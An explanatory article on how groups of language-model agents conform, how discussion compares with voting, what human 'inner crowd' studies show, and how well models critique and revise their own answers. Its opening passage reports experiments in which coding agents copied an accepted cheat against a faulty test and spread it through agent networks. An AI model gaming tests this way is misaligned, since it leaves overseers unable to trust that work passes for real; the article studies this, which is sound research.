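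Agents repeated an accepted cheat almost as often when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when identical code came from a teammate (all 84). Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem and cleared the shared record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, against 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. This is a good argument for having work reviewed in a fresh context.

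Honest dissent worked best when it came early. A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule left 20% of agents cheating if the cheat had no label, but 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% without warnings from honest agents and to 12% with them. No agents cheated on the second problem.

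These rates may not be typical of all models or all work. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four fifths of the agents were one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

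Copies of a model can also make a different choice as a group than each tends to make alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words and rewarded them for matching. A single Llama agent leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Neither word is correct, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy, but it does show that testing one copy can be a poor guide to what many copies will do together.

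### When copies discuss a question

In cooperative multi-agent discussion, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and try again. (This differs from debate, in which two sides argue for opposing answers before a judge.) The agents are usually copies of one model, and they agree far more readily than people do.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) simulated 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each person with a copy of one model and gave it that person's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the model groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

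Agreement among the copies did not mean they were right. When the cards showed neutral words instead of the familiar letters and numbers, the reasoning copies still agreed almost every time, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao also ran the original puzzle with the other agents' messages hidden. Agreement fell to 31% in chat mode, so those copies had been influencing one another, but it was still 91% in reasoning mode. Most of the agreement in reasoning mode therefore did not depend on discussion, and reducing social pressure would not have prevented it.

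Copies that give in to a majority can resemble Schlesinger at the White House. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that require an intermediate fact, just as naming the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower requires first identifying France. Scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. Some agents went along with it, and even when they could not see their own earlier answer, the researchers could still detect the fact behind that earlier answer inside all four models. The models may have worked out the fact again from the question, so this doesn't prove that they suppressed an opinion, but it does mean that unanimous answers can hide a disagreement. Hiding the earlier answer also made one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, yield on 89% of questions instead of 8%. The transcript, which commits a model to its answer, can therefore also help it resist a wrong majority.

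Copies of a model can also change their answers without seeing one another's, so not every change is conformity. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 multiple-choice questions and studied those on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

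A correct minority had little influence. Hao and colleagues also constructed sets of four peer answers with a known number of correct ones. When none were correct, the copy reading them ended up right 5.6% of the time. One correct answer raised this to 14%, two to 61% and three to 89%. In the unscripted discussions, about half of the copies that were wrong and had kept their answer when working alone had no correct peer.

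*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found the same tendency in transcripts of agents at work. Of 2,677 transcripts with a faulty group decision, 1,913 involved premature consensus, and in 1,053 the agents treated agreement itself as a reason to agree. In another 571, the agents settled on an early answer and never abandoned it.

### Discussion compared with voting

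Five agents that talk for three rounds use far more computation than a single answer, so some of their advantage may come from the extra attempts. A fair test compares discussion with asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison on seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote*. The Qwen model they tested averaged 72% accuracy alone, at most 74% with discussion, and 77% with a vote among five copies.

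They also explain this mathematically. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong answer a weight of 2, so its belief in the right answer is 3 out of 5, or 60%. It then reads five answers from copies with the same belief. On average, three are right and two are wrong. Adding these to its weights gives 6 and 4, which is still 60%. The belief may rise or fall in any one discussion, but its expected value stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale. Voting does better because it needs only a majority to be right. If each of five copies is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time.

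The argument assumes that an agent treats each answer as one more vote. An agent that could recognize the better argument would move toward the truth on average, and Choi and colleagues improved discussion by giving correct responses more influence. The argument also assumes that errors are independent, which makes voting look better than it is, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Across all 4,900 questions, Hao and colleagues found that the copies gained little from reading one another's reasoning. Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are a rough measure of cost.

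| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy answers | 75.1% | 700 |
| Five copies vote | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Five copies reconsider alone, then vote | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Five copies see the others' answers, then vote | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Five copies see the others' answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single answer, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were already skeptical audits, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere. In a new experiment with a small Llama model, five copies that discussed each question scored 57%. A vote among 16 separate answers used fewer tokens and scored 58%, a difference well within chance. After discussion, the copies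 all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled more often.

Discussion should help most when agents have different information, as in the pilot-selection experiment. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a similar task for five copies of the Llama model, each of which saw only part of the evidence. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. When the five copies discussed the task, they chose correctly 18% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. In 94% of cases, at least one copy left out something that it alone had seen. Larger models may share information better, but giving agents different information doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

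### Mixing different models

If copies agree because they are alike, groups of different models should do better than groups of copies. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) identifies mixing models as the most consistent explanation for gains in earlier research, and *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) urges researchers to mix models. However, most of the mixed groups in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) scored between the worst and the best same-model groups, so a developer who knew which model was best would usually have done at least as well by using only that one. In an exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi paired the Llama model with a Qwen model and found that their errors overlapped less, but voting barely improved.

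Zietsman (2026) describes experiments by Pappu and colleagues in which mixed teams performed up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even after the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams sought consensus when they should have deferred to the expert. A critic from another model family avoids this particular problem if it only reports faults and doesn't have to negotiate a joint answer.

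## What a person gains by arguing against their own first answer

A model critiquing its own work can't consult a colleague who knows something it doesn't, so the closest human parallel is a person who answers a question, looks for reasons the answer might be wrong, and answers again. Psychologists have measured how much this helps, mostly with numerical questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They use numbers because they can then calculate exactly how far off each guess is and compare a person's second guess with someone else's guess.

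### Guessing twice

Averaging guesses helps because people's errors differ. When many people answer the airport question, bias is how far their average is from the truth, and variance measures how widely their guesses scatter around that average. Averaging cancels much of the scatter, since some guesses are too high and others too low, but leaves their shared bias unchanged. Researchers usually measure accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared distance between guess and truth, because it splits into squared bias plus variance. With bias b and variance v, the average of K independent people's guesses has an expected squared error of b² + v/K.

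Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether one person could get some of this benefit alone. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), 428 people answered eight questions like the one about airports, then unexpectedly had to give a second, different answer to each. 255 people did so immediately and 173 did so three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess.

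Vul and Pashler expressed this benefit as a number of extra people. Two guesses from one person are worth 1 + λ people, where λ is 0 if the second guess adds nothing and 1 if it is as good as a stranger's. They estimated λ at 0.11 for an immediate second guess and 0.32 for one made three weeks later. If b² is 100 and v is 400, the expected errors are as follows.

| Guesses averaged | Calculation | Expected squared error |
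|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 100 + 400/1 | 500 |
| One person, twice in a row | 100 + 400/1.11 | 460 |
| One person, twice, three weeks apart | 100 + 400/1.32 | 403 |
| Two people, once each | 100 + 400/2 | 300 |

The benefit of averaging two guesses has replicated well, unlike the added benefit of waiting between them. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with psychology students in *Measuring the crowd within again*, after registering their analysis plan. Averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by 48 points for the 471 students who guessed again immediately, and by 50 points for the 140 who waited three weeks. The reductions in the original study were 47 and 95. In the replication, averaging did improve more on the second guess after a delay, so Steegen and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They also tested one group in a laboratory and the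 other online, so the groups differed in more than the delay.

In both studies, second guesses were less accurate than first guesses, whether or not people had waited before guessing again. In the replication's delayed group, the squared error was 517 for first guesses, 589 for second guesses and 467 for their average. Replacing the first answer with the second would therefore have made people less accurate. Self-critique may carry the same risk, because a model that revises its work normally replaces the old version.

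### Looking for reasons to be wrong

People may reconsider more effectively if they have specific instructions. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One likely reason is that people who already think they are being fair don't know what to do differently unless they are given a definite task, such as considering the opposite.

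The same technique reduces anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number someone has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a suggested number influenced experts less after they listed arguments against it. They argue that a number brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and that arguing against the number brings to mind knowledge that doesn't. A person's own first guess could also act as an anchor.

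In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig turned the strategy of considering the opposite into a method for making estimates, which they called dialectical bootstrapping. A person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of a few reasons why, decides whether those reasons suggest it was too high or too low, and makes a second estimate. The final answer is the average of the two.

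The method is meant to produce two estimates on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers call bracketing. Suppose the true value is 100. Estimates of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one of them at random. Estimates of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either. The second estimate can be much worse than the first and still help. If the first is 110, averaging it with any number between 70 and 110 gives a result closer to the truth than the first estimate alone.

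Herzog and Hertwig had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half used the dialectical instructions for their second estimates, and the rest simply estimated again. For comparison, the researchers also averaged each first estimate in the dialectical group with one from another participant.

| Second estimate | Reduction in error from averaging | Share of pairs that bracketed the truth |
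|---|---|---|
| Same person, plain repeat | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same person, dialectical instructions | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

By this measure, arguing against yourself helps a little over half as much as asking someone else. Of the 50 students who tried it, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate. The two groups also had different incentives. In the dialectical group, only the better of a student's two estimates counted toward a prize, which encouraged bold second estimates. But when Herzog and Hertwig gave another group the same incentive without the instructions, its accuracy improved by only 0.7%. Unlike that group, students in the dialectical group could see their first estimates while making the second.

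### Whether the instructions add anything

White and Antonakis reanalyzed the same data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013) and concluded that the instructions had added nothing. In the plain-repeat group, 20% of second estimates were identical to the first, compared with under 1% in the dialectical group. An identical estimate leaves the average unchanged, so its gain is zero. Herzog and Hertwig had used each person's median gain across questions, and 29 of the 51 people in the plain-repeat group had a median of exactly zero.

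An invented example shows how the median can mislead. Suppose someone answers five questions twice, and averaging each pair of answers improves their accuracy by −10, 0, 0, 20 and 30 years. The total improvement is 40 years, but the median is zero. If an instruction then makes the person change the two answers they had repeated, averaging might reduce one error by 5 years and increase the other by 5. The total is still 40 years, but the median is now 5, so the instruction appears to have helped even though the person is no more accurate overall.

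White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups. They suggest that people may have some sense of when they can't improve on an answer, and change those answers only when told to.

In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that people's reluctance to change their minds is psychologically real, and that a measure of accuracy should not exclude it. The instructions were meant partly to overcome that reluctance. They also pointed out that their result held in two variants of their measure that White and Antonakis had tested. But they conceded that the advantage of the instructions depends on how one measures accuracy.

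White and Antonakis have the stronger argument, at least for someone who mainly wants smaller errors. But besides preventing repeated answers, the instructions may have made second estimates somewhat more independent. Without the identical pairs, which can almost never bracket the truth, the bracketing rates are roughly 10% for plain repeats and 14% for dialectical estimates. The experiment doesn't establish that any added independence made people more accurate.

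Other ways of getting a different second answer may work better. Herzog and Hertwig report that people forecasting the 2007 Swiss election gained accuracy by averaging their own prediction with one they made from the perspective of someone unlike themselves. This resembles asking a model to review its work in the role of a skeptical customer.

### When second-guessing backfires

Deciding whether your first guess was too high or too low can make your second guess worse. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) examined this in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, in nine studies with 8,465 people. In most of the studies, participants estimated what percentage of survey takers had some preference, such as politics over sports, and then had to make a different second guess. Before the second guess, half the participants had to say whether the true percentage was higher or lower than their first guess.

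In the first five studies, the average beat the first guess 47% to 55% of the time without this extra question, and 46% to 50% of the time with it. The difference was statistically clear in three of the five. These percentages measure how often averaging helped, not how much, so they can't be compared directly with the reductions in squared error.

Gaertig and Simmons attribute this to how people choose a second guess. Someone who just guesses again may draw another number from the same range of plausible answers, so if the first guess was unusually high, the next will probably be lower. But someone who has to pick a direction may realize they don't know which is right and pick more or less at random. In the first five studies, about three quarters of first guesses were already too far from the middle of the scale, and people who had to pick a direction were more likely to move even further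 from it. In one study, on the winning margins of basketball games, having to pick a direction raised the share of these more extreme second guesses from 30% to 44%.

The extra question helped when the true answer was extreme, such as the 95% of participants who owned a television. For such items, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess 58% of the time with the question and 53% without it. For moderate items in the same study, the question reduced the rate from 51% to 48%. So its main effect was to push second guesses toward the extremes, which helped only if the first guess had been too cautious.

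The dialectical instructions also ask people to make the same decision about direction, but only after thinking of reasons, and Herzog and Hertwig didn't make them record their choice. Gaertig and Simmons's participants had to choose without being told to look for reasons. Their results are therefore evidence against second-guessing without new considerations, and are less informative about a careful search for mistakes. A prompt that makes a model declare its answer wrong before examining it could have a similar weakness.

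### The most one person can contribute

If two guesses are better than one, more guesses might be better still. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) tested this in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, using almost 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess how many small objects were in a giant plastic champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people entered repeatedly.

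Ten guesses from one person were as useful as single guesses from 1.6 to 2 people. By extending the curve, the researchers estimated that even unlimited guesses from one person would be only as useful as those from about 1.6 to 2.1 people. These figures include any improvement from players learning to guess better. When the researchers shuffled each person's guesses to remove this effect, the limit fell to about 1.5 people.

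The reason is that the variance between people has two sources. Some of it is noise, which changes each time a person guesses. The rest is personal bias, such as a habit of underestimating volumes, which affects all of that person's guesses. If τ² is the variance due to personal bias and σ² the variance due to noise, then:

- the average of K people's guesses has an expected squared error of b² + (τ² + σ²)/K;
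- the average of t guesses by one person has an expected squared error of b² + τ² + σ²/t.

As t grows, only the noise disappears, so unlimited guesses by one person are worth 1 + σ²/τ² people. In the casino data, personal bias contributed about twice as much variance as noise, which gives the limit of 1.5. In the earlier example, where v was 400, personal bias would account for 267 and noise for 133. Someone who guessed forever would reduce the expected squared error only to 367, well above the 300 that two people achieve with one guess each.

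In the casino, averaging two guesses submitted together reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%, compared with about 30% for guesses made more than five weeks apart. Players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. Even allowing for unlimited delays, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that one person's guesses could be worth at most one guess each from two people. They add that everyone was looking at the same glass, whereas in most real decisions people also have different information, which makes a second person more valuable still.

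### Repeated answers from one model

The same reasoning applies to a model. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) borrows the terms, calling repeated answers from one model an "inner crowd" and answers from several models an "outer crowd". Repeated sampling removes the noise in a model's answers but leaves any bias that comes from its weights.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured the reduction in noise by collecting 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, as the formula predicts. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) disputes how the earlier paper divides error into bias and variance. If a model's most common answer to a question is correct, the method counts all its error on that question as variance, even if the model is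 rarely wrong. A high share of variance therefore doesn't mean a model is erratic. The objection doesn't affect the finding that averaging reduces variance.

How much repeated sampling helps depends on the model and the question. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked three models for eight estimates, 30 times each. One question gave an unnamed online retailer's share prices up to 2023 and asked for its average price in 2024, which was $184.63. Claude Sonnet 4.5's guesses were close together, with a standard deviation of under $7, but they were all too low. Averaging them left an error of $41.63, the same as the average error of a single guess. About 98% of the squared error was bias, so the agreement among the 30 guesses didn't show that the estimate was reliable. Averaging did help Gemini 2.5 Pro estimate how many units of blood people donate each day. A single guess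 was off by 17% on average, but the guesses fell on both sides of the truth, so their average was off by only 1%.

Combining different models can reduce the bias specific to each, but not the errors they share. When Brenne and Meske pooled all three models' guesses about the share price, the error was $27.70, slightly smaller than the best single model's $29.30. But on five of the eight questions, averaging one model's guesses worked better than pooling all three.

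Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a similar pattern in a task much like the casino's. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated how many disks a jar contained from photographs of it. When three copies of one model discussed their estimates, the result was no more accurate than the average of their initial estimates. Discussion improved on that average when the group had one model from each company. Yet Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups, because adding weaker models can bring in more error than it removes. When the task was to judge scientific papers, Anthropic's model beat the mixed groups instead, so a developer might not know in advance which model to rely on.

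### Where the comparison breaks down

A fresh context doesn't contain the model's first answer, so a developer can get this benefit of a three-week delay almost immediately. But over three weeks a person may also learn something, or remember a fact that didn't come to mind before. The model learns nothing between sessions, though the prompt, a tool or chance may bring out something the first session missed. If the model has the relevant knowledge, an instruction to consider the opposite might bring it out and reduce bias as well as noise.

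The greater difference is between estimating a number and finding a fault. A person who guesses a date twice can average the guesses, which limits the harm from a poor second guess, but a developer with two incompatible patches has to choose between them.

The nearest equivalent to averaging is to collect the objections from several separate critiques. Suppose a patch has ten errors. Each critique has a 50% chance of catching each of nine of them, but the model can't detect the tenth because it follows from a false belief, like the one about UTC in the invoice example. Two critiques would find about 75% of the nine, and five would find about 97%. No number of critiques would find the tenth, and each extra one could add false alarms.

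## When a model criticizes and revises its own answer

Most systems have the model act on its own criticism. It writes an answer, looks for faults, replaces the answer with a revised version, and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition. A mistaken objection does no harm until it is acted on, but revising an answer to fix a fault that isn't there can make a right answer wrong.

### The arithmetic of revision

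Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right at first. When it reviews them, it spoils a right answer with probability h and repairs a wrong one with probability c. Its accuracy after one round is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

A round of revision helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, so h, the share of right answers it spoils, must be below c(1 − a)/a. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and corrects 30% of its mistakes (c = 0.3). Out of 100 answers, it corrects 3 of its 10 mistakes. Spoiling 3 of its 90 right answers, or 3.3%, would cancel that gain. If c stays at 30%, this limit on h falls quickly as the model becomes more accurate.

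| Initial accuracy | Share of right answers the loop can spoil before it does net harm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* and measured both probabilities for 11 models. GPT-4 Turbo initially scored 93.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When it revised its answers, it corrected 24% of the wrong ones and made only 3.2% of the right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell to 92.1%. With so few wrong answers to correct, its accuracy would fall if it made more than 1.6% of its right answers wrong. The much weaker Llama3-8B made 8.3% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose from 71% to 78% because it had more wrong answers to correct.

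### Invented faults

The instruction for the second pass can affect whether revision improves a model's answers. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions with Llama3-8B on math problems, general-knowledge questions and yes-or-no questions. The model's accuracy before revision averaged 65%. The last column below averages the formula's results across the sets of questions.

| Instruction | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy afterwards |
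|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 69% |
| Stay confident in right answers | 96.2% | 14.6% | 67% |
| Find the errors | 67.8% | 48.7% | 60% |

Telling the model to find errors led it to correct the most wrong answers, but also gave the worst overall result. On the yes-or-no questions, it corrected 62% of its wrong answers but abandoned 45% of its right ones. The instruction made it more likely to change an answer, but not much better at choosing which answers to change.

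Wrongly rejecting a right answer does damage only if the model then changes it to a wrong one. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) define h as the chance that the model decides to revise a right answer, multiplied by the chance that the revision is wrong. These two chances can be very different. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite review its own solutions to 100 olympiad math problems, 52 of which it had solved correctly. It rejected 41 of the 48 wrong solutions, but also 18 of the 52 right ones. At the revision step, it returned 15 of those 18 unchanged and made the other three wrong.

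The model also repaired nine wrong answers, so it finished with 58 right, a gain small enough to be chance. If it had acted on all 18 false alarms and spoiled those answers, it would have finished with 43. Tanveer therefore warns that a model can be a bad critic even if its revisions spoil few right answers. Each review covered only the last 2,000 characters of a solution, which might have prompted complaints about missing steps. However, a model from another company rejected only one right answer under the same conditions.

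Some critics accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones, while others do the reverse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of math problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. In the debates that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) analyzes, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones.

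When a model is usually right, even a lenient verifier's rejections can be mostly mistaken. Suppose the verifier that rejects 16.2% of right answers reviews 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. It will reject about 146 of the 900 right answers and 66 of the 100 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of its rejections will be mistaken.

Some apparent false alarms point to real errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases where a model objected to a proof that the dataset labeled correct. Most of the objections from GPT-5 mini and stronger models identified serious errors that the human labelers had missed, though smaller models invented many faults. Measured rates of h may therefore be too high for strong models on long proofs, where the labels are unreliable.

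### Why the early gains disappeared

The first reports of models correcting themselves were more encouraging than later ones, partly because some experimenters had helped the models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier experiments had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, which sets h to zero in the formula.

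Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the answer key. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Some of that gain came from elimination, since a model that learns its choice is wrong can pick another. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to change an answer, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4, also without the key, dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two on a sample of GSM8K problems. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy still fell, from 91.5% to 88%, when a neutral prompt told it that its answer might be right or wrong and asked it to report serious problems.

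A poor first prompt also produced apparent gains. In one task, a model had to write a text that used every word on a list. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%, but its feedback prompt stated the instruction to include every word more clearly than its original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the clear instruction in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any self-correction, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

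Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 survey of the research. They found no study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own work had reliably helped on general tasks. Self-correction did work where reliable outside feedback was available, where developers had trained the model extensively to correct itself, and on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can check separately. They concluded that models had more trouble finding their mistakes than fixing them.

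### Gains and losses in newer tests

Later benchmarks showed more gains, but these vary widely with the task and the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which uses up to 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table gives the average change in percentage points for several methods across a range of models. HumanEval is a programming test, and a dash means no result.

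| Method | GPQA science | GSM8K math | CommonsenseQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (accuracy) | 18.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Self-Refine | +22.1 | +5.3 | +1.1 | – |
| Chain-of-Verification | +18.9 | +5.8 | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| RCI | +1.4 | +0.5 | −3.7 | −5.3 |
| Reflexion, without tools | +0.7 | −18.8 | −16.1 | – |
| Reflexion, with tools | +8.3 | +3.4 | +2.3 | – |
| RARR, with outside sources | +18.3 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

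The biggest gains, on GPQA, are the least convincing because these models started at 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Something other than bad reasoning must have lowered their first scores, perhaps a weak prompt or answers the grader couldn't read. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning did about as well as the best correction methods on GSM8K, though not on most of the other tests.

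Chen and colleagues studied unreadable answers directly. A model may solve a problem but run out of tokens before it states the result, so the grader marks the answer wrong. If the model then states the same result on the second pass, the grader records a correction. A long review can also leave no room for the final answer, so a correct answer is recorded as having become wrong. With the same model and task, revision looked harmful under one set of prompts and helpful under another, although real changes in the answer had only a small effect both times.

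To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues took the reasoning that models had already written and forced a readable answer from it. This typically removed about 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect of real changes. In five tests with two large models, from Tencent and Nvidia, revision seemed to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but changes from one readable answer to another had no net effect. These five tests were small, but they give a reason to distrust any reported gain when unreadable answers aren't counted separately.

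### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Self-correction ought to work best when a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the standard example. A formula contains many conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution one condition at a time.

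In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) compared SAT with other tasks, without giving the models any tools. The table uses the multiple-choice versions of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. Its rates are calculated from the numbers of answers that changed.

| Task and model | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled (h) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Accuracy after |
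|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |

On SAT, the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones and left the right ones unchanged. The small gains on Humanity's Last Exam don't show the same ability. Claude Haiku changed most of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score rose slightly only because it had so few right answers to begin with. On BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At the rate it corrected wrong answers, 4.8% would have been enough to cancel its gain.

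Revision can also replace a good answer with a worse one when no answer is clearly right. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. The other four models improved, so Stav and colleagues treat this as a quirk of one model on one task. They suggest using a very high revision rate as a sign of a problem with the prompt.

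### The errors that strong models have left

A better model has fewer mistakes to repair, and those that remain may also be harder to repair. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 math problems each and asked them to correct their wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat, which was right 94% of the time, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which were right around 70% of the time or less, corrected 27% and 29% of theirs. Li's explanation is that weak models often make arithmetic mistakes, which a second look can catch, whereas strong models more often misread the problem or reason badly from the start. If a model misreads the problem the same way when it checks its solution, the solution will still seem correct.

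The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek-Chat's rate is based on only 30 errors, so its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both of the other models' rates. Li also had the models classify their own errors, and a model that doesn't understand its mistake may not classify it correctly. Stav and colleagues' results are mixed. On open-ended BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro repaired 9% of its errors, compared with 14% to 24% for the four weaker models, but on the multiple-choice version it did better than three of the four.

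Li's experiment also found that the model that identified more of its mistakes did not repair more of them. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% and repaired 29%, probably because it solved the problem again and sometimes got a better result. So a second attempt may help even when the critique contributes nothing. However, Li tested this only on wrong answers, and solving every problem again could also have made some right answers wrong.

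### Checking during reasoning, and training for it

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, check some of their work without being asked. This may be why a separate round of correction adds little. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its original accuracy on most tasks after correction.

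It is less clear how much this internal checking achieves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning, rather than testing them on their own mistakes, and found that many models corrected the errors as they continued, even without special training. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models do after they first reach a possible answer, and found that they mostly confirm it and rarely change it. This is not necessarily a fault, since a model that is usually right can lose more accuracy than it can gain by changing its answers.

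Olympiad proofs provide the best case for self-critique. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model write a proof, improve it, and then check it step by step under a separate prompt, with instructions not to fix anything. The model had to distinguish errors that break the argument from steps that only lack justification. An optional further pass removed mistaken complaints before the model revised its proof. Using this method without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and picked the one it judged best, the scores were between 21% and 38%.

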